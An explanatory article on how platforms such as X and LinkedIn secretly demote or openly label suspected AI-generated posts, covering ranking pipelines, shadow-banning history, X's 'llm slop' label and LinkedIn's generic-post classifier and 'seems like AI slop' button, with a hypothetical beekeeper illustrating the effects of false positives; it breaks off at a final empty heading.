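# Secret downranking and open labelling of AI-generated content on online platforms

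## How platforms demote, hide and label content

Online platforms can openly label content they believe is AI-generated, or secretly downrank it. A label is a notice on the post telling readers that its author used AI or may have. Downranking, or demotion, means lowering a post's position in feeds, search results or recommendations, or making it ineligible to appear there, without deleting it. Downranking is secret if the platform does not tell the author.

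Platforms introduced more measures against AI content as the amount of it grew. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists steps taken by eight platforms, including a Pinterest setting that shows users less AI content and Snapchat's decision to stop recommending videos made wholly with AI. "AI slop" is the common name for low-effort, mass-produced AI content, although platforms define it differently. A platform can mistake a person's own work for AI content under any of these measures, and the harm to that person depends on what the platform does to the post and whom it tells.

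### The stages of ranking

A large platform holds far more posts than it can score for each visit, so it builds a feed in stages. A quick, rough search first narrows the posts to a few hundred candidates that might suit the user. A slower model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate, and the platform sorts them by that estimate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes this design as broadly common to the major platforms, which differ mostly in what they count as engagement. YouTube predicts watch time, while Facebook predicts a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

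X, formerly Twitter, has opened its own version to inspection. It released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the notes to an update of 15 May, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that a similarity search picks out. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted. A model then predicts the probability of fifteen actions the user might take, and the system combines them:

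score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted probability of that action)

The system gives positive weights to likes, reposts and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. After adjustments, including one that stops a single author from filling the feed, it keeps the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes spam, gore and similar content.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a report counts −50. A post with a 10% predicted chance of a like and a 0.1% predicted chance of a report scores 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the predicted chance of a report doubles, the score falls to zero. This happens without a moderator looking at the post, because the model predicts reports from data showing that readers with this user's habits tend to object to similar posts.

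Demotion is hard to define because every feed has to rank most posts low. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, proposes defining demotion as an adjustment that the platform makes to an engagement-based score after computing it. Under this definition, a platform demotes a post if it halves the post's score because software marked it as AI-made, but not if the post ranks low because it is dull. The definition is harder to apply when platforms build judgements about a post, such as how likely it is to be hate speech, into the ranking model itself, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes as increasingly common. A model trained on data from users who mute machine-written posts could rank such posts lower without any rule against them, and the platform would then have no decision to announce.

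### Where a demotion can enter

The bluntest method is to leave a post out of the pool of candidates for recommendation, so that the platform never recommends it. Alternatively, the platform can keep the post in the pool but lower its score, in which case it may still reach a user whom it suits unusually well. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, adds that a platform can apply either method to only some users, by age, region or past behaviour. The post stays up in either case, and users can still find it on the author's page. Losing eligibility for recommendation therefore hurts a newcomer with few followers much more than an author who already has an audience.

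Platforms can also hide accounts and posts from search. *Shadowbanning* (2024) distinguishes a search ban, which removes an account or its posts from the platform's search index, from a search suggestion ban, which only stops the account's name from being suggested as someone types. The harshest type it describes is the ghost ban, which hides content from everyone except the account holder. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) compares shadow banning with Google's practice, since at least 2012, of delisting or downranking sites that infringe copyright. Few people look beyond the first page of results, so a low enough rank has nearly the same effect as removal.

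Small demotions can also greatly reduce a post's reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes a simulation of a post spreading through a network, in which demotion reduces the chance that a user sees the post in their feed. A 10% reduction left the post's reach almost unchanged, but a 20% reduction shrank it tenfold, and the post got no further than the poster's immediate contacts. The exact figures depend on the model, but the sharp drop follows from the way sharing multiplies. If each reader brings in 1.15 new readers on average, the audience keeps growing. A 10% cut lowers that figure to 1.035, which still produces growth, while a 20% cut lowers it to 0.92, so each round of sharing is smaller than the last and the post stops spreading.

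How soon a filter acts also affects how many people see the content. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, half of whom had offensive material filtered from view. In the first trial, the filter could act only after a member had reported a comment, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, software scored posts almost immediately and hid those that reached 0.70 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The trials concerned offensive content, but a platform that wants to hold back AI posts before they spread must also act early, and will be tempted to let software decide at the moment of posting.

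Authors have little chance of noticing any of this unless they are ghost-banned. A deleted post is visibly missing, but a demoted post, as Gillespie points out, has no "normal" reach against which to measure the loss. Reach also varies widely within a single account. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as its median one, according to a 2022 paper cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which people most often diagnosed their own shadow bans from a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). Because reach varies so much, a drop in engagement is weak evidence. Checking from a second account is a good test for a ghost ban but a poor one for a lowered score, since a post with a lowered score can still be found.

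### Shadow banning, old and new

Most people know covert downranking as shadow banning, a term that once had a narrower meaning. The practice predates the term. In MUDs, text-based game worlds that date from the 1970s, administrators could "toad" a player by removing the marker the system used to detect the player. Bulletin boards of the 1980s had a "twit bit" that quietly limited what a troublesome user could do. VICE's *Where Did Shadow Banning Come From?* traces the term to 2001 and the humour site Something Awful, whose moderators hid deliberate troublemakers' posts from everyone else. The site's creator, Rich Kyanka, told VICE that they did it as a joke and stopped within a year. Users could discover that their posts were hidden by logging out and looking for them.

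Other forums took the idea more seriously. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, described three secret punishments in *Suspension, Ban or Hellban?* on the blog Coding Horror. "Hellbanning" was another name for the same invisibility, "slowbanning" made every page load very slowly, and "errorbanning" showed the user random errors until they gave up. People who ran large communities told Atwood they relied on the first two. He agreed that the methods worked but found them somewhat disingenuous.

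Platforms with ranked feeds can reduce a post's reach without removing it. Facebook and Instagram announced in May 2018 that they would reduce the spread of misleading and sensational posts. In January 2019, YouTube said it would do the same for "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. YouTube later reported that American users spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. Gillespie notes that outsiders could hardly check this figure, because YouTube itself decides which videos count as borderline.

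In July 2018, Donald Trump accused Twitter of shadow banning Republicans after some of their accounts stopped appearing among its search suggestions. Twitter blamed a bug that had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts and declared, "We do not shadow ban." Leerssen observes that Twitter's definition covered only content that nobody but the author could discover, so the denial could be true even if Twitter ranked other posts lower without notice. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) calls this semantic sleight of hand and prefers the term "hidden content moderation". Researchers now mostly use the wider meaning of shadow banning, a reduction in a user's visibility without notice. In both senses, according to Leerssen, the affected user cannot detect the penalty.

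### Four questions of disclosure

"Secret" is a coarse word for all this, because a platform can be open with one audience and silent towards another. Leerssen separates publishing a rule from notifying the user it affects, and both of these from giving reasons and hearing an appeal. An unexplained penalty is hard to contest. A penalty that nobody mentions is harder still, since its target does not know there is anything to contest. With readers added, there are four questions to ask of any system:

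1. Is the rule public?
2. Does the platform tell the author that it has applied the rule to their post?
3. Does it give the author a reason and a way to appeal?
4. Does it tell readers?

Facebook has published detailed guidelines on what it demotes, which made it an exception among the platforms that Gillespie examined in 2022. But authors cannot learn from guidelines alone whether a particular post has broken them. Notice of individual decisions makes those decisions easier to challenge, as YouTube's handling of advertising revenue shows. Until 2018, creators usually could not tell which of their videos had lost the right to earn money. According to Leerssen, when YouTube began to show the status of each video, creators promptly used the information to accuse it of inconsistency and discrimination.

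Notifying users about moderation may also affect what they post next. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in which users whose comments were removed became less likely to post similar ones, while filtering comments from view had no significant effect. Facebook sent a notice only when it removed a comment, so the study does not separate the effect of the notice from that of the removal.

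In a hypothetical case, a beekeeper named Marta posts 300 words online about getting hives through the winter. Her prose is tidy and a little flat, and the platform's software wrongly rates it as machine-written. Four platforms that made this mistake could each treat her quite differently.

| What the platform does | Public rule | Notice to author | Reason and appeal | Notice to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
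| A lowers the post's score and says nothing | No | No | No | No |
| B publishes a policy of not recommending AI posts, then applies it silently | Yes | No | No | No |
| C has the same policy and writes to Marta, with a reason and an appeal form | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| D publishes a labelling policy, marks the post "made with AI" and leaves its reach alone | Yes | Only if she looks at her post | No | Yes |

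On platform A, Marta gets few replies and concludes that nobody cares about bees. Platform B has a public policy, but Marta wrote the post herself, so she has no reason to think the policy concerns her. Someone who did use AI could read it and work out what had happened. A public rule without individual notice therefore helps wrongly flagged people least. On platform C, Marta can object. On platform D, she keeps her audience, but every reader sees the accusation. She can see it too and reply underneath, but she has no formal way to remove it.

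Platforms A, B and C could all use an internal label, a tag on a post or account that affects ranking and that readers never see.

### What makes a platform suspect AI

Evidence that a post is AI-generated takes four main forms. The most direct is provenance data, which is metadata or a watermark that records how a file was made and that a platform can read when a user uploads the file. But a screenshot can strip metadata from an image, and text pasted from a chatbot usually carries nothing that a platform can read. A record of AI use also doesn't always settle whether a person or AI made the content, since a photographer may have used an AI tool only to remove a lamp post from a photograph.

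An AI detector is a program that estimates from content alone whether a machine made it. It needs no cooperation from the generator's developer, which makes it attractive for text. The detector outputs a score, so the platform has to choose a cut-off, as Nextdoor did for its rudeness filter. A lower cut-off flags more machine-made posts but also wrongly flags more human writers, such as Marta.

Posting behaviour, including an account's age, publishing frequency and reply speed, is evidence about the account more than the post. Risius and Blasiak's *What is shadowbanning?* summarises research that found that shadow bans were more likely for accounts that behaved like bots and for accounts less than two weeks old with fewer than 200 followers, a description that fits most genuine newcomers.

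User reports bring in human judgement. According to Hutchinson, LinkedIn lets people report comments as AI slop. Reports tend to arrive late, however. Nextdoor's first trial most likely had a weak result because much of a comment's audience had already seen it before anyone reported it. Trolls can also abuse reporting by falsely flagging other people's posts, as Risius and Blasiak warn. In a system like X's, reports also serve as training data for the ranking model, which learns to predict them.

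All four kinds of evidence can implicate an innocent person. A false positive is a human-made item that a system flags as AI-generated. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are AI-generated, and it helps determine how many of the flagged authors are innocent.

### Made with AI, or merely bad

Some rules against AI content target its origin, while others target conduct or quality. Snapchat does not recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, and on its face this rule applies regardless of a video's quality. Other measures on Hutchinson's list address spam and copying, which were common long before AI. Reddit acts against AI-generated spam, and YouTube limits what people can earn from AI-generated rip-offs of other creators' work. Facebook's demotion rules, as Gillespie described them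 in 2022, already covered clickbait, which users say they dislike, and unoriginal posts, which it treated as a sign of low-quality publishing.

Platforms often treat signs of AI use as evidence of low quality, and signs of low quality as evidence of AI use. A platform that wants fewer low-quality posts has no good way to measure whether a post is worth reading, so it may use an AI detector's score instead. A platform that wants less AI-generated content cannot see how a text was made, so it may look for repetitive phrasing, heavy posting and complaints, though people can produce all of these without AI. Gillespie found an earlier case at YouTube of a standard being borrowed for another purpose. The people who rated videos as conspiratorial or misleading, to train the software that demotes them, used the same manual that Google gives its search quality raters.

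The difference determines how a wrongly flagged author can defend herself. Marta can answer a charge of using AI with her drafts, but they wouldn't help against a charge of low quality, where she would have to show that her advice on hives is sound. If the platform announces a rule about quality and enforces it with an AI detector, she may spend her appeal defending her advice when the detector flagged her wording.

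## X: an internal label for machine-written replies, published in 2026

X automatically attaches an internal label, "llm slop", to replies that look machine-written. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so the label implies that a reply is both machine-written and of poor quality. Readers never see it. In August 2026 X published code that affects how visible posts are in its main feed, along with a tool that shows some users the labels on their own accounts and posts. "Llm slop" is the clearest known case of an internal label for AI text, though X keeps important parts of the system secret.

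### Why X checks replies

Replies attract spammers because a reply under a popular post reaches that post's audience. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, complained in February about bots that answer posts with bland commentary and often add a question to waste more of the poster's time. Such software is known as "reply guy tools". Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blames money. In July posts that Search Engine Journal reported, he wrote that most of the accounts in one spam attack were posting "thought-leadership slop" about AI to grow their audiences and attract paid promotion offers from AI companies.

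X's first step, in February, was to block automated replies sent through its API, the interface that lets programs post, unless the original poster had mentioned or quoted the replying account (Cubbins, 2026). This does not stop a person who pastes a chatbot's answer into the reply box, or a tool that operates a web browser as a person would, because neither uses the API. To catch those replies, X has to judge the reply itself or the account's behaviour.

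### What triggers the label, and who escapes it

The most detailed description of "llm slop" is second-hand, from a user who analyses each release of X's code. According to this user, "llm slop" is one of three automatic labels for reply spam and targets AI-written replies under large accounts. The other two are for replies posted suspiciously fast and for gibberish. Each label lasts 30 days, which is close to permanent for a single reply because most conversations on X end long before then.

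Several kinds of reply escape:

- X skips replies by large accounts.
- Since 24 November, it has skipped a reply if the post it answers mentions the replier by username.
- In early December, it began to skip a reply that answers someone else's reply to the same person. A week earlier, one of X's own software tests had specified the opposite.

Answering one's own reply earns no exemption.

Suppose Marta, the beekeeper whose tidy prose looks machine-written to software, comments under a famous gardener's post about bees. The gardener has never mentioned her, so X can label her comment. If the gardener answers and Marta writes back, her second comment is exempt, even if it is just as tidy. The exemptions treat attention from another person as a sign that an account is genuine. That is sensible, since few people keep replying to a bot for long. But people who reply to strangers still risk being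 mislabelled, and someone with few followers has to reply to strangers to be noticed.

It is harder to establish how far the label lowers a reply. The fullest public account of how X demotes replies is Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, an independent blogger's reading of the code released on 13 August. It concerns a different label, RiskyHighVizReply, and does not connect it to "llm slop". It does show how a neighbouring part of the system, which looks for coordinated spam, gets from suspicion to demotion:

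1. X sets some replies aside without examining them. These include replies in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, replies made directly to the opening post, and replies by government accounts or by accounts with a high internal reputation score.
2. A language model reads the thread and picks out replies that look like coordinated spam.
3. Fixed rules discard the finding if the newest reply is not among those picked, if the thread's author has already answered that account, or if the model picked only one reply.
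4. If the finding survives, X sets the ranking score of the flagged replies to zero and applies the label.

A second route applies to threads where the original poster or the person being replied to has more than 15,000 followers. Grok, the AI model built into X, rates replies in these threads from 0 to 3, and a reply rated 0 gets the label.

The blogger also found that some accounts can lose reach without being labelled. Before applying the label, the program checks whether the reply's author is a government account or has a high reputation score. If so, it skips the label but still records the ranking score of zero. The finding comes from reading the code, not from observing the live system, and only X knows how often this happens. Still, it shows that the lack of a label on the large accounts that "llm slop" skips does not prove that they keep their reach.

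### Inferring shadow bans from outside

Before August 2026, outsiders could study restrictions on X only by looking for their effects. In the largest early attempt, made when the platform was still Twitter, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan checked more than 2.5 million profiles for restrictions that an outsider can detect, such as an account missing from search (*Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, 2021).

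They then tested Twitter's explanation that these restrictions were bugs. A random bug would scatter restricted accounts evenly among users. They mapped interactions between users around selected accounts and found that restricted users clustered together, which was statistically unlikely if the bug explanation was right. A model in which restrictions spread between contacts like an infection fitted the data better. The researchers also trained software to predict from a profile's features whether Twitter had restricted it.

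The study made random error an implausible explanation for the restrictions, but it could not identify the rule behind them. People who behave alike tend to talk to each other, so a rule against some behaviour would produce clusters of restrictions even if Twitter never looked at anyone's contacts. The method also relied on finding something missing, so it could not detect a post that was still in search but had a lower score in the feed.

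Individual users had similar tools on a smaller scale. For example, the developer behind Roboin Blog built Shadowban Scanner, which looks for signs of shadow bans on X. None of these tools could show users the platform's own record of what it had done.

### The August release and the label report

X began to share that record on 13 August 2026. It said it was publishing the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You feed so that people could judge whether the platform was limiting their reach. Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, suggested users give the code and their own account data to an AI chatbot and ask it what was affecting their posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported that Coleman's team would also consider changes to the code from outsiders.

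Roberg's *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* found that the May code could not run and lacked the files holding the weights for likes, reports and other actions. The August code includes scoring weights, which X has since adjusted. By early December, a like reportedly counted for 0.708 points and a report for −234, so a 0.3% predicted chance of a report would cancel out a 100% predicted chance of a like.

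The tool, called Under the Hood, is a page where users can download a report on the previous month. X first offered it to a random group of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the month. Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) reproduces one report, which covers 383 posts from July. X had labelled two of them (0.52%) as SPAM_HIGH_RECALL, which, according to the report, means that automated systems found that a post may contain spam and that X would not recommend it to people who did not follow the author.

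The label's name refers to recall, the share of real spam that a detector catches. A detector set for high recall usually catches more innocent posts as well. The report showed that X suspected two posts of being spam and what X had done about them. It did not identify the posts, so the author could not tell whether X was right. It linked to the code and X's help pages but gave no way to appeal. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) made a similar complaint about monthly totals in a raw data file, which few people would want to open.

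X has since expanded the tool twice. In September, it began telling users about restrictions made to comply with local laws, according to Washenko's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026). Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026) adds that the tool names the country behind the restriction, which helps an author tell a government's demand from X's own decision.

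On 30 October, X began to list the affected posts. According to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026), it does so only when fewer than 5% of an account's posts in the period received the relevant label. The two posts in Roboin Blog's report would now qualify. But an account with ten posts, the minimum for using the tool, can never see a list, because one labelled post is already 10%. An account needs at least 21 posts for one label to fall below the limit.

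The 5% rule probably makes the list less useful to spammers, because X would label most of their posts. It also denies the list to the people with the most to complain about. A detector that mistakes Marta's style for a machine's will do so repeatedly. If X labels three of her 40 posts (7.5%), she learns the number but not which posts they were, though she would have been told which if it had labelled only one.

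### What X has not published

X published the label's effect and exemptions but not its definition. It left out the prompts, the written instructions that its language models follow when they judge posts. According to a comment in the code, this was to make the system harder to game. For a label such as "llm slop", the prompts matter more than most of what X released. If a language model decides what counts as slop, its instructions are the closest thing to a rule, and an author who could read them might see why a reply failed. Coleman's suggestion has the same problem, since a chatbot cannot explain a decision from instructions it does not have.

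The public files also omit several of the cut-offs for how severe a violation must be, giving only 9.99 as a placeholder. Readers can see that a score above a cut-off leads to a penalty, but not what the cut-off is.

X also keeps some of its switches private. In November it added labels for posts that bait users into replying, sharing or clicking. According to X's description of one label, X ignores predicted replies when ranking posts that carry it. The public code does not include the final switch for this penalty, so outsiders cannot confirm whether the penalty is on.

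Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* notes that X released a small demonstration version of its ranking model, about three gigabytes in size, and uses a larger one in production. Since X says its model does most of the ranking, the code shows how the system's parts connect but not why it ranked a particular post where it did.

Researchers had criticised earlier releases on similar grounds. Dataconomy reported that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described the January 2026 code as "redacted". Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) acknowledged that no other major social network had published as much, but the researchers it consulted did not think the code would help anyone trying to understand how X works. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI,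 doubted that partial publication would bring clarity while Grok's role in ranking was unclear. The August release answers part of this criticism by including visibility rules and giving users some data about themselves, but it does not let outsiders check how often X's judgements are wrong.

X's reply-spam code counts how many replies it flags, how many it clears and how often it skips a label because the author is exempt. X could publish those totals without revealing any prompts, and they would give the public a better idea of the system's reach than another batch of source files. An error rate would take more work, since someone would have to check a sample of the flagged replies by hand.

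### A visible label in testing

X is also developing AI labels that readers can see. It was testing a "Made with AI" label in February. On 10 November, its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed a more detailed version at an industry conference in New York. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that the new labels indicate whether and how a post's author used AI. They also explain why X's automated system flagged the post, which gives the author something specific to dispute. X hopes to use authors' responses to train the system.

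For an author, this is almost the reverse of "llm slop". If X puts the visible label on Marta's post, she can see the accusation and the grounds for it, and object. But her readers see it too, and Hutchinson suggests they may be less likely to share a labelled post. That could also lower the post's ranking on X, because predicted shares count towards its score. Hutchinson also warns that false positives could annoy creators. How much a false label harms them will depend on how quickly X removes it after a successful objection, since most of a post's audience arrives early.

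### Whether a label that users must look for counts as disclosure

Under the Hood lets users look up information but does not notify them, so Marta has to suspect a problem and know that the tool exists before she can check. X had planned to notify users in at least some cases. In 2023 it previewed an alert telling users that it had added a label to their account that might reduce their reach, with an explanation and an option to appeal, according to Fortune (2023). The example concerned sensitive media, but a similar alert would suit replies that X suspects are machine-written.

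The eligibility rules further weaken the tool, because X shows reports only to owners of accounts at least a year old. This excludes new accounts, which are more prone to shadow bans.

The reports also arrive late. X generated Roboin Blog's July report on 8 August, after any 30-day label from the first week of July would have expired. The blog's author confirmed access to the tool only on 31 August, when every 30-day label from July would have expired. The wait for access was part of the pilot, but a monthly report will always reach some people after the penalty has ended, and restoring a reply's visibility doesn't help once the conversation is over.

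The tool counts as disclosure for established users who already have suspicions, and the list of posts makes it much more useful to them. It also gives journalists and researchers official evidence that X limits reach through labels, which outsiders once had to infer from millions of profiles. But offering the tool is not the same as telling the author. X records the label when it applies it, so it could message the author then, while there is still an audience to win back.

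## LinkedIn: reduced reach for generic AI posts

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, has explained more openly than X what kind of writing it wants to demote, but it tells the affected authors less. In May 2026 it announced that it would often show posts its systems classified as generic only to the author's direct contacts. In August it began telling some authors that readers thought their posts seemed like AI. That notice is about readers' reports, and LinkedIn has not said that it will tell authors when its software demotes a post.

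### How LinkedIn built its classifier

LinkedIn's executive editor, Laura Lorenzetti, said in Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop — and AI Comments* that members were creating 14% more content than a year earlier. She attributed the growth partly to AI, which helps people post but also lets them produce a lot of very poor material. LinkedIn did not want to penalise everyone who used AI, so it tried to build software that could distinguish generic posts from original ones.

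Editors and content managers first labelled thousands of posts as either generic or original, following detailed definitions of high and low quality. Several people usually reviewed each post to keep the labels consistent. LinkedIn then trained machine learning models on the labelled posts to detect the same patterns in new ones. The system also learns from how members engage with posts.

The editors labelled posts by whether they were generic, not by whether AI wrote them. An editor can see that a post about leadership contains nothing but platitudes, but not whether a chatbot or a person wrote it. A model trained on these labels therefore learns what LinkedIn's editors consider generic. Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore* reported that LinkedIn was also targeting obvious AI phrasing, such as "it's not X, it's Y".

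LinkedIn built separate classifiers for comments, based on the wording and on how quickly and often an account comments. Accounts using automated tools tend to comment faster and more often than a person would. LinkedIn's terms of service already banned such tools, so the comment classifiers help enforce an existing rule, whereas generic posts don't break any such rule.

LinkedIn leaves a generic post up but often shows it only to the author's direct (first-degree) connections. For Marta, the beekeeper, that might mean 60 people. This limit especially hurts authors on a professional network, where people post partly to reach employers and clients they haven't met.

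### What the 94% figure measures

According to The Next Web, LinkedIn claimed that its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Next Web called this figure accuracy, but the wording better fits the share of generic posts that the system caught. On that reading, the figure doesn't measure how many original posts the system flagged by mistake, and a system that flagged every post on LinkedIn would score 100%.

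The claim could also mean that 94% of the flagged posts were generic, or that the software agreed with the editors on 94% of all posts. Each reading implies a different number of wrongly flagged authors, and under some readings that number also depends on how common generic posts are. LinkedIn has not published the data needed to settle this. The Next Web and The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* pointed out that nobody outside the company knows how often LinkedIn flags legitimate posts.

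A false positive rate from LinkedIn might not answer Marta's question either. The company probably tested its software against its editors' labels, in which case "correct" means that the software and the editors agreed. If both judged Marta's post to be generic, the test would count that as a success, even though she wrote every word herself. To find out how often the system demotes human work, LinkedIn would have to run it on posts it knew were written without AI.

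### Readers as a source of evidence

On 30 July LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, explained in a post, "Slop is hard to define and the definition changes" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). Reports from readers would help LinkedIn adjust its models as the definition changed.

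LinkedIn also withdrew "enhance your post", a tool that rewrote members' drafts with AI, and replaced it with a proofreader meant to preserve the writer's voice. *What happens if your LinkedIn post gets tagged as AI slop* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the company had offered AI writing features since 2023 and added "enhance your post" in 2024. For more than two months after the May announcement, LinkedIn kept offering the tool while preparing to demote posts that sounded generic, so members who used it could have lost reach as a result.

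Social Media Today reported that Srinivasan wanted members to hear from "real humans on what sounds authentic", and not just have an AI detector review a post "and get it wrong". But in the same announcement, Srinivasan also introduced new classifiers for "AI-slop or generally low-quality content", which would reduce how much of it appears in suggested posts and posts from outside a member's network, according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn’s Feed Is 41% Fake and the Cleanup Starts Now*. SiliconANGLE's *LinkedIn cracks down on users posting ‘AI slop’ after previously encouraging it* (2026) added that readers' reports are one of several signals that inform those classifiers.

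The classifier can therefore learn readers' mistakes. Readers who press the button mostly go on instinct, as O'Sullivan notes, and people are unreliable at recognising AI text. If enough of them report plain, orderly posts like Marta's, the classifier may learn to treat such prose as slop. It could then demote writers whom nobody has reported.

LinkedIn has given two accounts of what a report does to the reported post. In early August a spokesperson said that flagged posts would lose reach, much as they do when someone answers "not interested", according to O'Sullivan. Later that month Sam Corrao Clannon, who leads LinkedIn's products for creators, described the button mainly as a way for members to control their own feeds. Social Media Today took this to mean that someone who reports a post will probably see less from its author, but that the post's wider reach will fall only if many people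 report it. Both accounts may be right if the spokesperson meant reach in the feed of the person reporting. LinkedIn has not published a threshold or a formula.

Members may report posts simply because they dislike them. Waldemar Ingdahl of the Institute for Futures Studies raised this with Srinivasan, and told Inc. that LinkedIn had to keep members confident that reports reflected quality, not disagreement or a coordinated campaign. Members post under their real names among competitors and former colleagues, which could make unfair reports tempting. Srinivasan answered such concerns in general terms, writing that no single report decides a post's reach and that LinkedIn has safeguards meant to stop members using reports against one another unfairly, according to TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* (2026). These assurances address a single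 hostile reader better than a coordinated group. LinkedIn has not described the safeguards, perhaps because doing so would help people get around them.

### What fell by 40%

In August, Srinivasan announced that members were seeing "40% less views on what we classify as AI slop" than a few weeks before, as quoted in Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working*. The figure covers total views of everything LinkedIn puts in that category, not the penalty for each post.

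Suppose ten slop posts received 1,000 views each in July, for a total of 10,000, and the total in August was 6,000. LinkedIn could have cut every post's views by 40%, or hidden four posts and left the other six alone. Members might also have published only six such posts in August, in which case the total would have fallen without any demotion. LinkedIn was blocking automated posting and had just withdrawn its rewriting tool, and both changes could have reduced the supply. It was also introducing new classifiers, and a change in what they classify as slop would affect the total too.

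Some reports misread the 40% figure. TweakTown's *Over a million LinkedIn posts have been flagged as AI slop* presented it as the loss people suffer when they paste in AI-written posts, and TechCentral.ie's headline presented it as a reduction in the amount of slop. TechSpot correctly read it as a fall in views, which leaves open whether members are publishing less AI content. A 40% drop in an author's own statistics would therefore be no particular sign that LinkedIn has demoted her, and a post confined to 60 contacts could lose far more.

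The figure also doesn't show how much the button contributed, because Srinivasan credited both readers' reports and changes to LinkedIn's detection systems, and the company has not separated the two. The TechRadar journalist, who had used the button a few times, wrote that his feed was still full of slop.

TweakTown's headline also misreported a million people as a million posts. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Srinivasan's figure was for people who had clicked the button in its first two weeks. They may have reported far more than a million posts, or fewer if many of them reported the same popular ones. LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion registered users, so fewer than one in a thousand had used the button. That is still a lot of feedback for training a classifier, but it comes from people who care enough about AI writing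 to open a menu and complain, and other readers may have different tastes.

### What the author learns

Once a post has drawn enough reports, its author may see the message "Some members told us this post seems like AI" in Post Analytics, the page where members see statistics on their own posts, according to TweakTown. Only the author can see the message. LinkedIn has not said how many reports trigger it. Srinivasan told members that LinkedIn was assuming good intent and wanted to give helpful feedback.

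Srinivasan said the notice would appear "when members feel your post may have come off as inauthentic", and the final text also refers only to members. SiliconANGLE had described the planned notice as a warning that LinkedIn itself thinks a member is relying too heavily on AI. The final text does not mention the classifier or any loss of reach, so an author who reads it can't tell whether LinkedIn agreed with those members or acted on their reaction.

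| What happens to the post | Likely effect on its reach | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier rates it generic and few readers report it | Often limited to direct contacts | Nothing |
| One reader reports it | That reader probably sees less from the author | Nothing |
| Many readers report it | May fall more widely | Some members thought it seemed like AI |
| The classifier rates it generic and many readers report it | Often limited to direct contacts | Some members thought it seemed like AI |

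Authors whose posts LinkedIn demotes early are also less likely to get a notice. If the classifier limits Marta's post to her 60 contacts soon after she publishes it, few people will see it and even fewer will report it, so she will probably never get enough reports to trigger the notice. An author whose post spreads widely before it annoys people is much more likely to get one.

LinkedIn's announcements did not offer an appeal against the classifier's decision or against a run of reports. In a report to California's attorney general on the second half of 2024, LinkedIn wrote that it generally lets authors appeal if they think it has wrongly found a breach of its terms. But Corrao Clannon said that the slop button is not "a reporting path for policy violations", so reporting a post as slop does not mean accusing its author of breaking the terms, and that appeals process seems not to apply.

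### Why complaints are hard to find

It is hard to find LinkedIn members complaining that the platform demoted a post they wrote themselves. Members do complain about reach, but the Change.org petition *LinkedIn: Stop Rewarding Influencer AI Slop and Restore Organic Reach for Professionals* objects that LinkedIn demotes too little slop. It accuses the platform of promoting influencers who produce slop at the expense of ordinary professionals. Its organiser says that they tried to raise the problem with LinkedIn and got only a one-way support ticket or a dismissive comment from an executive. The petition was online by April 2026, before LinkedIn announced its classifier.

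TikTok's visible labels offer a comparison. *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026) describes the case of Nikolai Savic, who makes elaborately edited cooking videos and has five million followers on TikTok. He told The Wall Street Journal that TikTok had labelled some of his videos as AI-generated although he had edited them himself. Followers began to assume that he only used AI. "This hurt my reputation so much," Savic said. Because the labels were visible, he could identify the affected videos and describe the harm.

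A LinkedIn author whose post was wrongly demoted would see only a disappointing number of views. The lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that LinkedIn rarely makes mistakes, since many authors could be wrongly demoted without knowing it. If LinkedIn notified authors whenever its classifier limited a post, they could dispute individual decisions, and LinkedIn could count how often they were right. This would help show how common mistakes are.

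### Allowing AI but punishing generic writing

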